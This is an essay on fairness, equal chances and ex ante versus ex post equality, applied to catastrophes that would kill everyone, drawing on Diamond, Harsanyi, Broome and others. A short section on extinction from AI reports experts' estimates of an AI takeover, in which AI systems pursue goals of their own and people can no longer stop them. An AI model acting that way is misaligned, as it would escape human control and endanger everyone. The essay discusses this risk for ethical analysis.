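# Fairness and Equal Chances When a Catastrophe Would Kill Everyone

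## Equal odds of death and the question of fairness

The ethics of fair chances concerns how to share out the probability of getting a good when the good cannot go to everyone who needs it. A hospital with one donor kidney and two equally suitable patients can give the kidney to one outright or toss a coin. Many people find the coin toss fairer, although one patient goes without either way. The economist Peter Diamond argued for that preference for lotteries in welfare economics in 1967, and the philosopher John Broome later based a theory of fairness on people's claims to a good.

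If all of humanity faces a single risk that would kill everyone or no one, each person has the same probability of dying, and nobody ends up better off than anybody else. This differs from the case of two patients who need the same kidney, where one gets it and the other does not. It raises the question of whether anyone can say that such a risk treats them unfairly. The question applies to extinction caused by a large asteroid or by artificial intelligence.

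Whether extinction would be unfair is a narrower question than whether it would be bad. An outcome can be terrible without being unfair to anyone, and leaving one child at a party without cake can be plainly unfair even though it is trivial.

### Chances beforehand and outcomes afterwards

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a person with a one-half chance of survival has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A person's expected value is then their probability of survival, and the sum of these values over a group is the expected number of survivors.

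Economists distinguish "risk", where the probabilities are given, from "uncertainty", where people have to supply them. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato use roulette as an example of the first and betting on a horse race as an example of the second. Everyday speech uses "risk" for both.

A policy can be judged ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how people end up in each possible outcome. Someone who cares about equality has to decide whether to equalise prospects or outcomes, because the two aims can conflict. Mongin and Pivato take an example from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. Under one policy, A gets 3 units of well-being and B gets 1, whichever way a fair coin lands. Under another, A gets 4 and B gets 0 on heads, and the reverse happens on tails. The second policy is more equal ex ante,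 since each person's expected well-being is 2, whereas under the first it is 3 for A and 1 for B. But the first is more equal ex post, since the gap between them is 2 however the coin lands, compared with 4 under the second.

An ex ante egalitarian works out each person's expected value and then compares people, whereas an ex post egalitarian compares people within each possible outcome before taking the probabilities into account.

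### Independent and perfectly correlated risks

How many people will die together depends on both each person's probability of death and how the risks are connected. Two people's risks are independent if learning that one has died doesn't change the probability that the other will. They are perfectly correlated if both people die or neither does. A risk that is perfectly correlated across a whole population kills everyone or no one.

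Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, illustrate the point with a planner protecting three buildings against an earthquake. The planner can either make two of them perfectly safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of standing. The first plan produces exactly one collapse, while the second produces one on average, with a spread that depends on how the failures are correlated. If the buildings fail independently, there is an 8 in 27 chance that none falls, 12 in 27 that one does, 6 in 27 that two do, and 1 in 27 that all three do. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all three stand with probability two-thirds and all three fall with probability one-third. Blanchet and colleagues note that the correlation depends on soil, epicentre and the alignment of the buildings, and that the planner may not know it.

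The contrast between independent and correlated risks is extreme at the scale of humanity. Suppose that each of eight billion people has a one-in-ten chance of dying. If the risks are independent, about 800 million people will die, give or take some tens of thousands, and the chance that everyone dies is effectively zero. If the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies and otherwise nobody does. Each person's odds are the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, 800 million.

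Risks can also be linked so that one person's loss is another's gain. Rowe (2019), in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off*, calls these inversely correlated. In one of his cases, a treatment will leave one of two children blind and the other with full sight, and chance decides which. In his perfectly correlated case, a hundred people have even odds of all going blind or all keeping full vision. Everyone in both cases has a one-half chance of blindness.

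### Three prospects for two people

A small table shows the difference between equal chances and equal outcomes. It has two people, A and B, and two equally likely states of the world, such as heads and tails on a fair coin. In each state, a person gets 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. A prospect lists what each person gets in each state, with A's outcome first.

| Prospect | State 1 (probability ½) | State 2 (probability ½) | Chance of survival for A and B | Number of survivors |
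|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain favour | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | Always one |
| One-winner lottery | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ and ½ | Always one |
| Common fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | Two or none |

In the certain favour, A lives and B dies however the coin lands. In the one-winner lottery, the coin decides which of them lives. In common fate, it decides whether both live or both die. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) use the same three prospects to introduce the conflict between ex ante and ex post equality.

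The expected number of survivors is one in every row, so it does not distinguish the prospects. Each individual's chance of survival distinguishes the certain favour from the other two, but not the one-winner lottery from common fate. In both the lottery and common fate, A and B each live in exactly one of two equally likely states, so each has a ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ chance of survival.

What separates the one-winner lottery from common fate is correlation and nothing else. Let *q* be the probability that both people survive, and keep each person's own chance fixed at one-half. A then survives alone with probability ½ − *q*, and so does B. The remaining possibility, that both die, must have probability *q* as well, since the four have to add up to 1. So *q* works like a dial that anyone can turn from 0 to ½ without touching either person's odds:

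- At *q* = 0 exactly one person always survives, which is the one-winner lottery.
- At *q* = ¼ the two risks are independent.
- At *q* = ½ the two live or die together, which is common fate.

The standard correlation coefficient here is 4*q* − 1, which runs from −1 in the one-winner lottery to +1 in common fate. If A cares only about staying alive, A has no reason to care about the value of *q*, because it doesn't affect A's own chance of survival. Any moral difference between the one-winner lottery and common fate must therefore come from something other than each person's own chance.

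### What a complaint is

A complaint, as the term is used here, is a person's ground for objecting on their own behalf to what someone has done. A person can have a complaint without voicing it, so the fact that nobody could voice one after an extinction does not rule complaints out.

Two conditions narrow this idea. The first, which Rowe takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that a person's complaint must rest on how the decision affects them. Rowe imagines a stranger choosing a treatment for Ann that will leave her either blind or fully cured, while Bill will have partial sight whatever the stranger does. Ann is certain to end up either worse or better off than Bill, but Bill has no complaint because the choice doesn't affect him.

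The other condition is that there must be somebody to complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry requires this for justice in general. When cancer cuts a talented person's life short, we may call it an injustice only metaphorically, unless some agent contributed to it. The agent need not have meant harm, and negligence can be enough. On this view, an asteroid strike wrongs no one if nobody could have prevented it, but people might have a complaint against a government that could have deflected the asteroid and neglected to.

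A comparative complaint is that one has been treated worse than someone else. If several people have equal claims to a pie and John gets a much thinner slice than the rest, he can complain, but only because of what the others got. His fair share depends on how many people had a claim to the pie. A non-comparative complaint concerns one's own treatment and would stand however others had fared. If the host had promised John the whole pie and then failed to give it to him, he could object even if no one else got any. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where they illustrate two forms of justice, and the same distinction applies to complaints.

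Treating people equally can conflict with giving them what they deserve. Suppose several candidates deserve an honour about equally, but there are not enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some treats the rest worse than their equals. Honouring none removes that inequality but gives every candidate less than they deserve. A catastrophe that kills everyone is similar in structure to honouring none.

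Applying the distinction to the three prospects shows when a person can compare themselves with someone better off. In the certain favour, B can point to A's better chance beforehand and A's survival afterwards. In the one-winner lottery, both people have the same chance beforehand, but the loser can point to the winner afterwards. In common fate, neither person is better off than the other at either time. These comparisons alone don't settle whether anyone has a valid complaint. The loser of a fair lottery may have nothing to object to. A person who dies in common fate loses just as much as a person who dies alone, so they may still have a non-comparative complaint if someone owed them protection.

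It is also unclear whether justice applies in such a case. According to the encyclopedia, justice settles conflicts between people's claims, and other values take over where their interests converge, as when an official decides how much food to store for an emergency. Whether a shared risk of death is a case of that kind depends on whether everyone has the same interest in running the risk, and equal odds of dying do not establish that.

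### Extinction from AI

Several people who build AI systems or study their safety now treat human extinction from AI as a real risk. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than humans, is closer than he had ever believed, and that we do not know how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned there of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports both statements in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia. Christiano added that if development continues as fast as possible, the odds are "something like a coin flip", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between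 10% and 25%. Nolan (2026) reported his estimate in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, when the company warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These probabilities are personal judgements rather than known chances like those of a roulette wheel, and other informed people would give different figures.

Christiano's coin flip also differs from the table's coin. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals of their own "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover, but he allows that humanity might survive. If a disaster killed many people but spared others, some people might have had better odds than others all along.

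We therefore assume for now that everyone has identical odds of death. There are reasons to doubt this, and even people with equal odds may have unequal amounts to lose, but the assumption puts the fairness question in its simplest form. Under it, extinction is the common fate case with eight billion people instead of two, and with whatever probability one thinks right instead of one-half.

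## Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond argued for lotteries in reply to a theorem that gives equal chances no weight. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi set out conditions under which society should rank risky policies by adding up people's expected utilities. By that measure, the certain favour, the one-winner lottery and common fate are equally good. Diamond objected to the tie between the certain favour and the lottery. His example does not challenge the tie between the lottery and common fate, and neither do the main later attempts to give weight to equal chances.

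### Harsanyi's theorem

Mongin and Pivato point out that the classic works on social welfare did not account for uncertainty. Harsanyi added it by using the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in the 1940s. In that theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a person's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of these numbers, or expected utility. The scale is partly arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, gives numbers that represent the same preferences.

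Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and all the lotteries they might face together. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its three assumptions in a compact form:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high. If someone also finds it strictly better, society ranks it strictly higher.

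The last assumption is the Pareto principle, applied to prospects rather than final outcomes. It implies Pareto indifference, meaning that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

These assumptions imply that the social value of a lottery is a weighted sum of individual utilities, *W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*, with positive weights. Equal weights require a further condition of symmetry between people, as Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

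The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which means that two lotteries giving everyone the same expected utilities have the same social value. Social value can therefore depend only on those utilities. Since society also maximises expected utility, the social value of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their values, weighted by the probability of each lottery. Each person's expected utility behaves the same way. A function of the individual utilities that preserves these averages must be linear, so social value is a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

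Our two people, A and B, show this at work. Let the social value of both dying be 0, and let the value of exactly one surviving be 1, whichever of them it is. We want to know the value of both surviving. In the one-winner lottery and in common fate alike, A and B each have a one-half chance of survival, so each of them is indifferent between the two prospects. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent as well. Since society goes by expected value, this gives

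½*W*(1,1) + ½*W*(0,0) = ½*W*(1,0) + ½*W*(0,1),

and so *W*(1,1) = 2. Saving a second person adds exactly as much as saving the first. The indifference between the lottery and common fate is therefore what forces social value to be a sum in this case.

There is a separate dispute about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen held that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such", because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer that the utility and well-being scales must coincide if a classical utilitarian's ranking of certain outcomes can be extended to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves thinks the disagreement is largely about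 words, since "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. The dispute matters little when the only outcomes are life and death, because there are no intermediate levels of well-being on which the scales could differ.

### Diamond's example

Diamond objected to the second assumption, that society's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility, and specifically to the independence axiom. According to this axiom, for any lotteries *p*, *q* and *r* and any probability α above 0, *p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is at least as good as α*q* + (1 − α)*r*. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, must therefore leave their ranking unchanged. The rationale is that *r* has the same probability in both mixtures, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

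Diamond imagined a government with one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. The argument runs as follows:

1. The government has no reason to favour either person, so it is indifferent between (1, 0), where A gets the good, and (0, 1), where B does.
2. Mix each of these half and half with (1, 0). Mixing (1, 0) with itself gives A the good for certain, which is the certain favour. Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives the one-winner lottery.
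3. By the independence axiom, mixing two equally good things with the same third thing produces two equally good mixtures. The government must therefore be indifferent between the certain favour and the lottery.
4. But the lottery is better, because it gives B a "fair shake". So the axiom is wrong for social choice.

The same argument works state by state. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence for cases without given probabilities, lets us ignore any state in which two options have the same result. If the coin lands heads, A gets the good under either policy. If it lands tails, B gets it under the lottery and A gets it under the other policy. The government has already judged these outcomes equally good, so the lottery is no better. A weaker condition, state dominance, is enough for this conclusion. Under this condition, an option is at least as good as another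 overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, observe that one might defend indifference because exactly one person gets the good under either policy. In support of lotteries, they recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, since only in some such way were "those having equal rights put upon an equal footing". He added that lots guard against partiality and oppression. That second reason depends on the chance that whoever chooses will be biased or corrupt, whereas Diamond's example is meant to support the lottery even when the government is perfectly impartial.

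### Defending the indifference

Harsanyi defended the independence axiom. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), he replied in 1975 that people who act for society must meet, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than they do in private. Sen answered that he did not take a higher standard of rationality to mean that axiom. Harsanyi's reply does little to persuade someone who shares Diamond's intuition, because the dispute is about whether valuing a fair lottery is irrational.

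Fleurbaey (2006) gives a more searching argument in *Assessing risky social decisions*. Suppose a device has the winner's name written on it. If the name is A, using the device is the same as simply giving A the good. If the name is B, an impartial judge should find this neither better nor worse. Since the judge would reach the same verdict with either name, it should make no difference if nobody can read it. A tossed coin is much like this device, because its starting conditions determine how it will land. On this view, the coin merely gives both people the illusion that they can win. Fleurbaey thinks a truly random device would be no different, because the judge would still know that one person will win and one will lose.

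The argument is strong against the claim that a coin toss gives the loser something of substance. It is weaker against the claim that the toss treats people fairly, and Fleurbaey concedes that we would prefer the toss if A had been picked for being the niece of the king's butler. The argument is also limited in catastrophes where people share a common fate, because the judge does not know in advance how many will live and so no longer has the advantage of knowing the final distribution of luck. Fleurbaey therefore thinks that for such risks the judge should go by people's own prospects, unless the judge has better information than they do.

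### Putting the fair chance into the outcome

Many philosophers, including Broome, have tried to keep both the sure-thing principle and the preference for the lottery by describing the outcomes more fully. If the hospital simply gives A the kidney, B dies without ever having had a chance at it, whereas if A wins it in a coin toss, B dies after having had a fair chance. These are different outcomes, and the second may be better. The principle then no longer forces a tie, because the two policies have different outcomes even when the coin lands heads and A gets the kidney.

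Suppose we subtract an amount *f* whenever someone has been denied a fair chance. The certain favour then scores 1 − *f*, while the lottery scores 1. Common fate gives both people the same chance and leaves either two survivors or none, so it scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. With this redescription, the lottery ranks above the certain favour but still ties with common fate.

If we may add any feature we like to the description of an outcome, we can explain away every apparent violation of the independence axiom, and Fleurbaey remarks that the axiom then "loses its bite". Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This prevents the axiom from becoming empty, but we then need an independent account of what is unfair and how bad it is, which the axiom cannot supply. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social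 rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, agree that a richer description answers Diamond's objection, but complain that Broome and the economist Peter Hammond, who took a similar approach, left too much of the account implicit for practical use.

Counting "A lives after a fair toss" as an outcome also creates a technical problem. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that yield a single outcome for certain. But if A was certain to live, there was no fair toss, so a lottery that yields this outcome for certain makes no sense.

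### Epstein and Segal's quadratic function

Epstein and Segal take Diamond's side and ask what could replace the independence axiom. They keep expected utility for individuals and the Pareto principle for society. In place of independence they put two weaker conditions:

- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between *p* and *q*, it is also indifferent between α*p* + (1 − α)*q* and (1 − α)*p* + α*q*. In Diamond's example, a lottery that gives A a one-third chance and B two-thirds is as good as one with these chances swapped.
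- **Randomisation preference.** If society is indifferent between *p* and *q*, but one person prefers *p* and another prefers *q*, then an even mixture of the two is better than either.

The defence of mixture symmetry is that ranking one lopsided lottery above the other would favour one of the two people, which contradicts the original judgement that their interests balance.

These conditions, the Pareto principle and a technical continuity requirement all hold exactly when some quadratic function of individual expected utilities represents society's ranking. Such a function can include the utilities themselves, their squares, and products of two of them. It must also rise whenever anyone's utility rises and be strictly quasi-concave, meaning that averaging two different but equally good lists of utilities always gives a better list.

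A simple function of this kind for two people is

*W* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + 2 × *U*₁ × *U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the expected utilities of A and B, and so their chances of survival. The first two terms are Harsanyi's sum. The product rewards equality, because two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The three prospects score as follows:

- Certain favour: 1 + 0 + 2 × 1 × 0 = 1.
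- One-winner lottery: ½ + ½ + 2 × ½ × ½ = 1.5.
- Common fate: ½ + ½ + 2 × ½ × ½ = 1.5.

A lottery that gives A a one-third chance and B a two-thirds chance scores about 1.44, so an uneven lottery is better than giving one of them no chance but worse than an even lottery.

Harsanyi and others objected to any such preference for lotteries. Suppose the coin has landed and A has won. If it was better to toss a coin than to give A the good outright, it seems better to toss again, and then again, so that nobody ever gets the good. Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changed the situation because B has now had an equal chance, and society's ranking after the toss should take account of this.

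We can illustrate the reply with our function. Once A has won the first toss, society can give A the good, toss again or give it to B. Epstein and Segal score each option by the chances it would have given the two people from the start. Keeping to the result gives each person an overall chance of ½, which scores 1.5. Tossing again whenever A wins would have given A an overall chance of only ¼ and B a chance of ¾, which scores 1.375. Giving B the good even when A wins would have made B certain to get it, which scores 1. So society does best to give A the good.

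Harsanyi also asked why an official's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal do not think it has to be. In one of their cases, someone's organ fails, and doctors can transplant organs without risk or cost. Society could let the patient bear the loss, or it could draw lots to choose someone who must swap organs with the patient. A utilitarian would be indifferent, but Epstein and Segal can say that the organ failure was already the result of a natural lottery and that a second lottery would make things worse. In their theory, an equal chance that arises by accident can count for as much as one that an official creates.

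The drawback of this theory is that society's choice now depends on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen, which Hammond's defence of expected utility rules out. Even with the updating rule, the theory still conflicts with state dominance. The lottery scores 1.5 and the certain favour 1, even though their outcomes are equally good whichever way the coin lands. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider this conflict the more serious problem. They say that anyone who wants more equality than Harsanyi's sum allows must choose between irrationality, which means breaking state dominance as Diamond does, and paternalism, which means overriding people's shared preferences about their own prospects.

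### When chances are worth having

Another way to favour lotteries is to change the theory of what is good for individuals. Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call Diamond's judgement "Diamond Fairness" and ask which views about individual risk and social inequality can accommodate it.

Their answer compares two quantities. Suppose that $100 can go to Ann or to Bob. If both are risk-neutral, an even chance of the money is as good for each as a sure $50, which is the lottery's certainty equivalent. Suppose also that a planner who dislikes inequality thinks that one of them having $100 and the other nothing is exactly as good as both having $40. That $40 is the equality equivalent of the unequal distribution. The planner should then prefer the lottery, since it is as good as $50 each, while giving the money to one of them outright is only as good as $40 each. When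 people share the same attitude to risk and society follows the Pareto principle, Diamond Fairness holds exactly when the equality equivalent is lower than the certainty equivalent, meaning that society is more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

This is a problem for rank-dependent utility theory, a popular rival to expected utility in which people may give a probability more or less weight than its face value. Suppose that each of two patients weighs a chance *p* of a kidney as *p*². An even chance is then worth a quarter as much as the kidney itself, so the lottery is worth ¼ + ¼ = ½ in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient. A planner who only adds up people's good would avoid the lottery, and one who prefers it must dislike inequality enough to outweigh the loss.

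Bradley and Stefansson prefer a theory in which a chance is itself a good with diminishing returns. Going from no chance to an even chance then benefits a patient more than going from an even chance to certainty. If an even chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney, the lottery is worth 1.2 in total, so even a planner who cares nothing about equality would prefer it to giving one patient the kidney for certain. They note that a similar assumption helps to explain why many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones.

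They acknowledge that the theory has an awkward consequence. If chances benefit a bold person more than an anxious one, a planner who maximises total good should sometimes give the bold person better odds, even though both need the kidney equally. The theory also implies that a patient who loses the toss and dies has still gained something by having had a chance. Fleurbaey's argument about the unreadable name challenges this claim. Even if having a chance is a benefit, the theory does not distinguish the lottery from common fate, because each person has an even chance in both and the total is 1.2 either way.

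### Helping the person with the worse chance

H. Orri Stefánsson, one of the two authors, has also defended a principle about chances that does not depend on any particular theory of individual good. Suppose one patient has a 50% chance of living through the year and another has a 67% chance, and a hospital can raise either patient's chance by ten percentage points. Under this principle, if the two are alike in every other relevant way, the hospital should help the first. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but the first patient is worse off and so has the stronger claim to help.

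Stefánsson calls this the weak Pigou–Dalton principle for chances, after a principle in economics that favours benefits to the worse off over equal benefits to the better off. It applies only when the two people would be equally well off if they survived, would face the same risks afterwards, and would affect others in the same way by living or dying. Under those conditions, it is better to raise the lower chance than to raise the higher one by the same amount, as long as this does not reverse the gap between them. Diamond's judgement follows. If A has a ½ chance and B has none, adding ½ to B's chance produces the one-winner lottery, whereas adding it to A's produces the certain favour.

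The principle conflicts with state dominance for the same reason that Diamond's judgement does, and Stefánsson argues that we should give up state dominance. Suppose Ann enjoys risks to her own well-being and Bell dislikes them. One policy gives Ann an even chance of 30 or 70 units of well-being and gives Bell 50 for certain. Another policy swaps their prospects. Both women prefer the first policy. Yet in each state the two policies produce the same two levels of well-being with the names exchanged, so an impartial planner who accepts state dominance must be indifferent between them. Stefánsson thinks it wrong to ignore what both women want when satisfying them would not make the distribution of well-being worse in either state.

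This is a good reason to doubt that state dominance holds for every social choice, but it only partly supports Diamond's conclusion. Ann and Bell agree about which policy they want, whereas the two patients who need the same kidney disagree and may have identical attitudes to risk. Stefánsson replies that once we admit one exception to state dominance, it is hard to see why unequal chances should not justify another. The example also requires a measure of well-being that does not come from choices between lotteries. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, a person who obeys their axioms cannot prefer an even chance of 30 or 70 to a certain 50, since both have an expected utility of 50.

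### Why common fate escapes the objection

The scores of the three prospects under these theories are easiest to compare side by side.

| Way of scoring | Certain favour | One-winner lottery | Common fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with a penalty *f* for denying someone a fair chance | 1 − *f* | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic function of chances | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum with an even chance worth 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

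The tie in the last two columns does not depend on the numbers we chose. Any theory that first values each person's own prospect, and only then combines the results, must give the lottery and common fate the same score, because each person's prospect has the same value in both. The correlation between A's and B's fates does not affect those values, so the theory cannot take it into account. Stefánsson's principle does not break the tie either, since A and B have equal chances in both cases and neither has the lower one.

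To break the tie, a theory has to take into account how people fare together in each outcome. We could apply the quadratic function to each outcome and then average the scores, instead of applying it to people's chances. Two survivors would score 4, one would score 1 and none would score 0, so common fate would average 2 and the lottery 1. But the certain favour would also score 1, so the scores would no longer support Diamond's preference for the lottery. A preference for common fate of this sort comes from valuing equal outcomes rather than equal chances.

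Epstein and Segal describe a version of their function for larger populations. It equals the square of people's average expected utility minus a penalty proportional to the variance, which measures how far individuals' expected utilities lie from the average. If eight billion people have the same chance of surviving, the variance and the penalty are both zero, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or nine in ten.

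That doesn't make the risk acceptable. With two people and the earlier quadratic function, complete safety for both scores 4. A shared one-in-ten risk of death gives each a 0.9 chance of survival and scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.42. If A were safe and B faced a two-in-ten risk, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the score would be slightly lower, at 1 + 0.8 + 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 3.40. The shared risk is much worse than safety because both people are less likely to live. But it is the best way to divide that amount of danger, and someone who cares only about equal chances has no objection to how it is shared.

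## Broome's theory of fairness as proportionate treatment of claims

If we want to count the denial of a fair chance as part of what makes an outcome bad, we need to know when denying someone a chance is unfair. Broome's theory of fairness offers an answer. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when, if ever, fairness requires us to choose between candidates at random, and argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. He developed the theory in the paper "Fairness" (1990) and the book *Weighing Goods* (1991).

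Broome's theory makes fairness entirely comparative. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, likens it to whether two people are equally rich, which we can't tell from one person's bank balance. Similarly, we can't tell whether a hospital has treated a patient fairly without knowing how it treated the other patients with a claim to the same thing.

### What a claim is

Broome starts from the reasons for giving a good to one person rather than another. *Fairness* (Hooker 2005) discusses his example of a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. The candidates are alike except that one has special talents, which make her more likely to carry out the mission well but no more likely to survive it. Her talents are a good reason to send her. But the others are not owed the good of staying behind just because they are less talented. All the candidates have a claim to that good, and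 hers is as strong as anyone's.

A claim, then, is a reason that consists in a duty "owed to the candidate herself". Broome distinguishes claims from both ordinary reasons of benefit and side-constraints. Benefits, such as the mission's better prospects if the talented candidate goes, can be added up and weighed against one another to decide what to do. Side-constraints settle by themselves what we may do. Many people think, for example, that a hospital may not take a sleeping patient's liver to save somebody else, however large the benefit. A claim is less rigid than a side-constraint, because other considerations can outweigh the unfairness of neglecting it, but it is also not simply a benefit to add to the total. If the commander sends the talented candidate because she is the best person for the job, the decision may be right, but it overrides her claim and so treats her unfairly.

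Broome does not fully explain where claims come from. He mentions needs, desert, contracts, debts of gratitude, and rights such as property rights or a right to life, and otherwise relies on our ordinary understanding. Not every need creates a claim. Piller gives the example of needing an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour he has helped in the past may owe him an onion, but hardly anybody else does.

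Before we can apply Broome's theory, we also have to decide what people have claims to, which the theory doesn't specify. Suppose a young patient and an old one need the same scarce treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient has the stronger claim, but if sick people simply have a claim to medical treatment, the two claims are equal.

### Proportion and satisfaction

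Broome's central principle is that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Equal claims should be satisfied equally, and stronger claims more than weaker ones. But weaker claims should still be satisfied to some degree, since they "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones".

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the principle with a debt. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The amounts differ, but the two claims are equally strong, because Romeo has as much reason to repay one man as the other. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, he meets half of each claim, which is fair. If he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the other 20, he meets a quarter of each claim, which is equally fair on Broome's theory.

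Romeo does something wrong if he keeps money that he owes, but Broome does not count it as unfairness. Broome places two requirements on claims: "they should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally". The first, which he calls the satisfaction requirement, is that we should meet everyone's claim, other things equal. Fairness concerns only the second. Romeo breaches the satisfaction requirement more seriously when he pays 5 and 15 than when he pays 10 and 30. Some critics, including Hooker as well as Wintein and Heilmann, count meeting claims as part of fairness.

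The two requirements also differ in whether claims can be added up. They can under the satisfaction requirement, so meeting five is better than meeting one, but not under the fairness requirement. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one other person, and all six have equal claims. Whoever the rescuer saves, someone with an equal claim gets nothing. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance. He still thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good of saving them overrides fairness.

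Broome rejects weighing claims against one another because it would fail to give "proper recognition to the people's separateness". Piller thinks this needs no separate defence, because it already follows from the principle of treating equal claims equally. When five claims compete with one, the rescuer could treat all six people equally only by saving none of them. We therefore sometimes ought to act unfairly, as Broome accepts.

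### Why a lottery is only second best

Broome's main argument for his theory is that it explains, better than any other he knows, why it can be fair to use a lottery. Consider again the two patients who have equal claims to one kidney. The hospital has three options:

- It can give A the kidney outright. The patients then have unequal chances and unequal outcomes.
- It can toss a coin. The patients then have equal chances, but one gets the kidney and the other doesn't.
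- It can throw the kidney away. The patients then have equal chances, namely none, and equal outcomes.

Only throwing the kidney away is perfectly fair. The coin toss is the next fairest because it treats the patients equally in one respect, and giving A the kidney outright is the least fair. This ranking is consistent with Diamond's judgement that the toss is better than giving A the kidney outright. Broome wrote in 1994 that an equal chance provides "a second-best type of fairness" (quoted in Veldhuijzen 2022, *The Fairness of Lotteries*).

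Broome thinks the hospital should still use the kidney, because it is surely worth giving up some fairness to avoid letting a patient die unnecessarily. But a hospital that uses the kidney can't treat the patients with perfect fairness, and tossing a coin is the fairest way to decide who gets it.

The benefit of using a good does not always outweigh the unfairness of giving it to only one person. Piller imagines two children who cannot agree on what the family should do on Sunday afternoon. Their parent suggests drawing lots, but each child would rather stay at home than see the other win, and says that losing would be deeply unfair. They have a point on Broome's theory, because staying at home would treat them equally and the draw would not. Two competing firms might likewise argue that a public resource should go to neither rather than to one by lot. Broome has no formula for such cases,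 so we have to judge in each one whether the benefit is large enough, as it plainly is with a kidney.

### What a chance gives the loser

Broome says that a lottery gives each candidate "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Many readers have taken this to mean that a chance of a kidney is a lesser substitute for a kidney, and that the hospital can give both patients a chance when it can't give both a kidney.

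Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues against the idea that a chance of getting a good is a surrogate satisfaction of a claim to it. Suppose several hungry people have only one can of food between them, and we give each of them a can opener before we decide who gets the can. Everyone has reason to accept an opener, because they may need it. But the people who don't get the can are no better off for having an opener, and it would be cruel to call the openers surrogate satisfaction. Henning thinks chances are like the openers. A chance matters to us because of the good it may bring, and if we treat it as an extra good, we count the same thing twice.

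He supports this with an example. A rescuer can save only one of two people, and will either toss a coin or save whoever's name is already written on a slip of paper. If you are one of the two and think the name is slightly more likely than not to be yours, you should hope that the rescuer uses the slip. But if the chance provided by the coin were a good in itself, it could outweigh a small enough improvement in your prospects of survival. You would then have reason to hope for the coin even though you thought it made you more likely to die, which Henning considers absurd.

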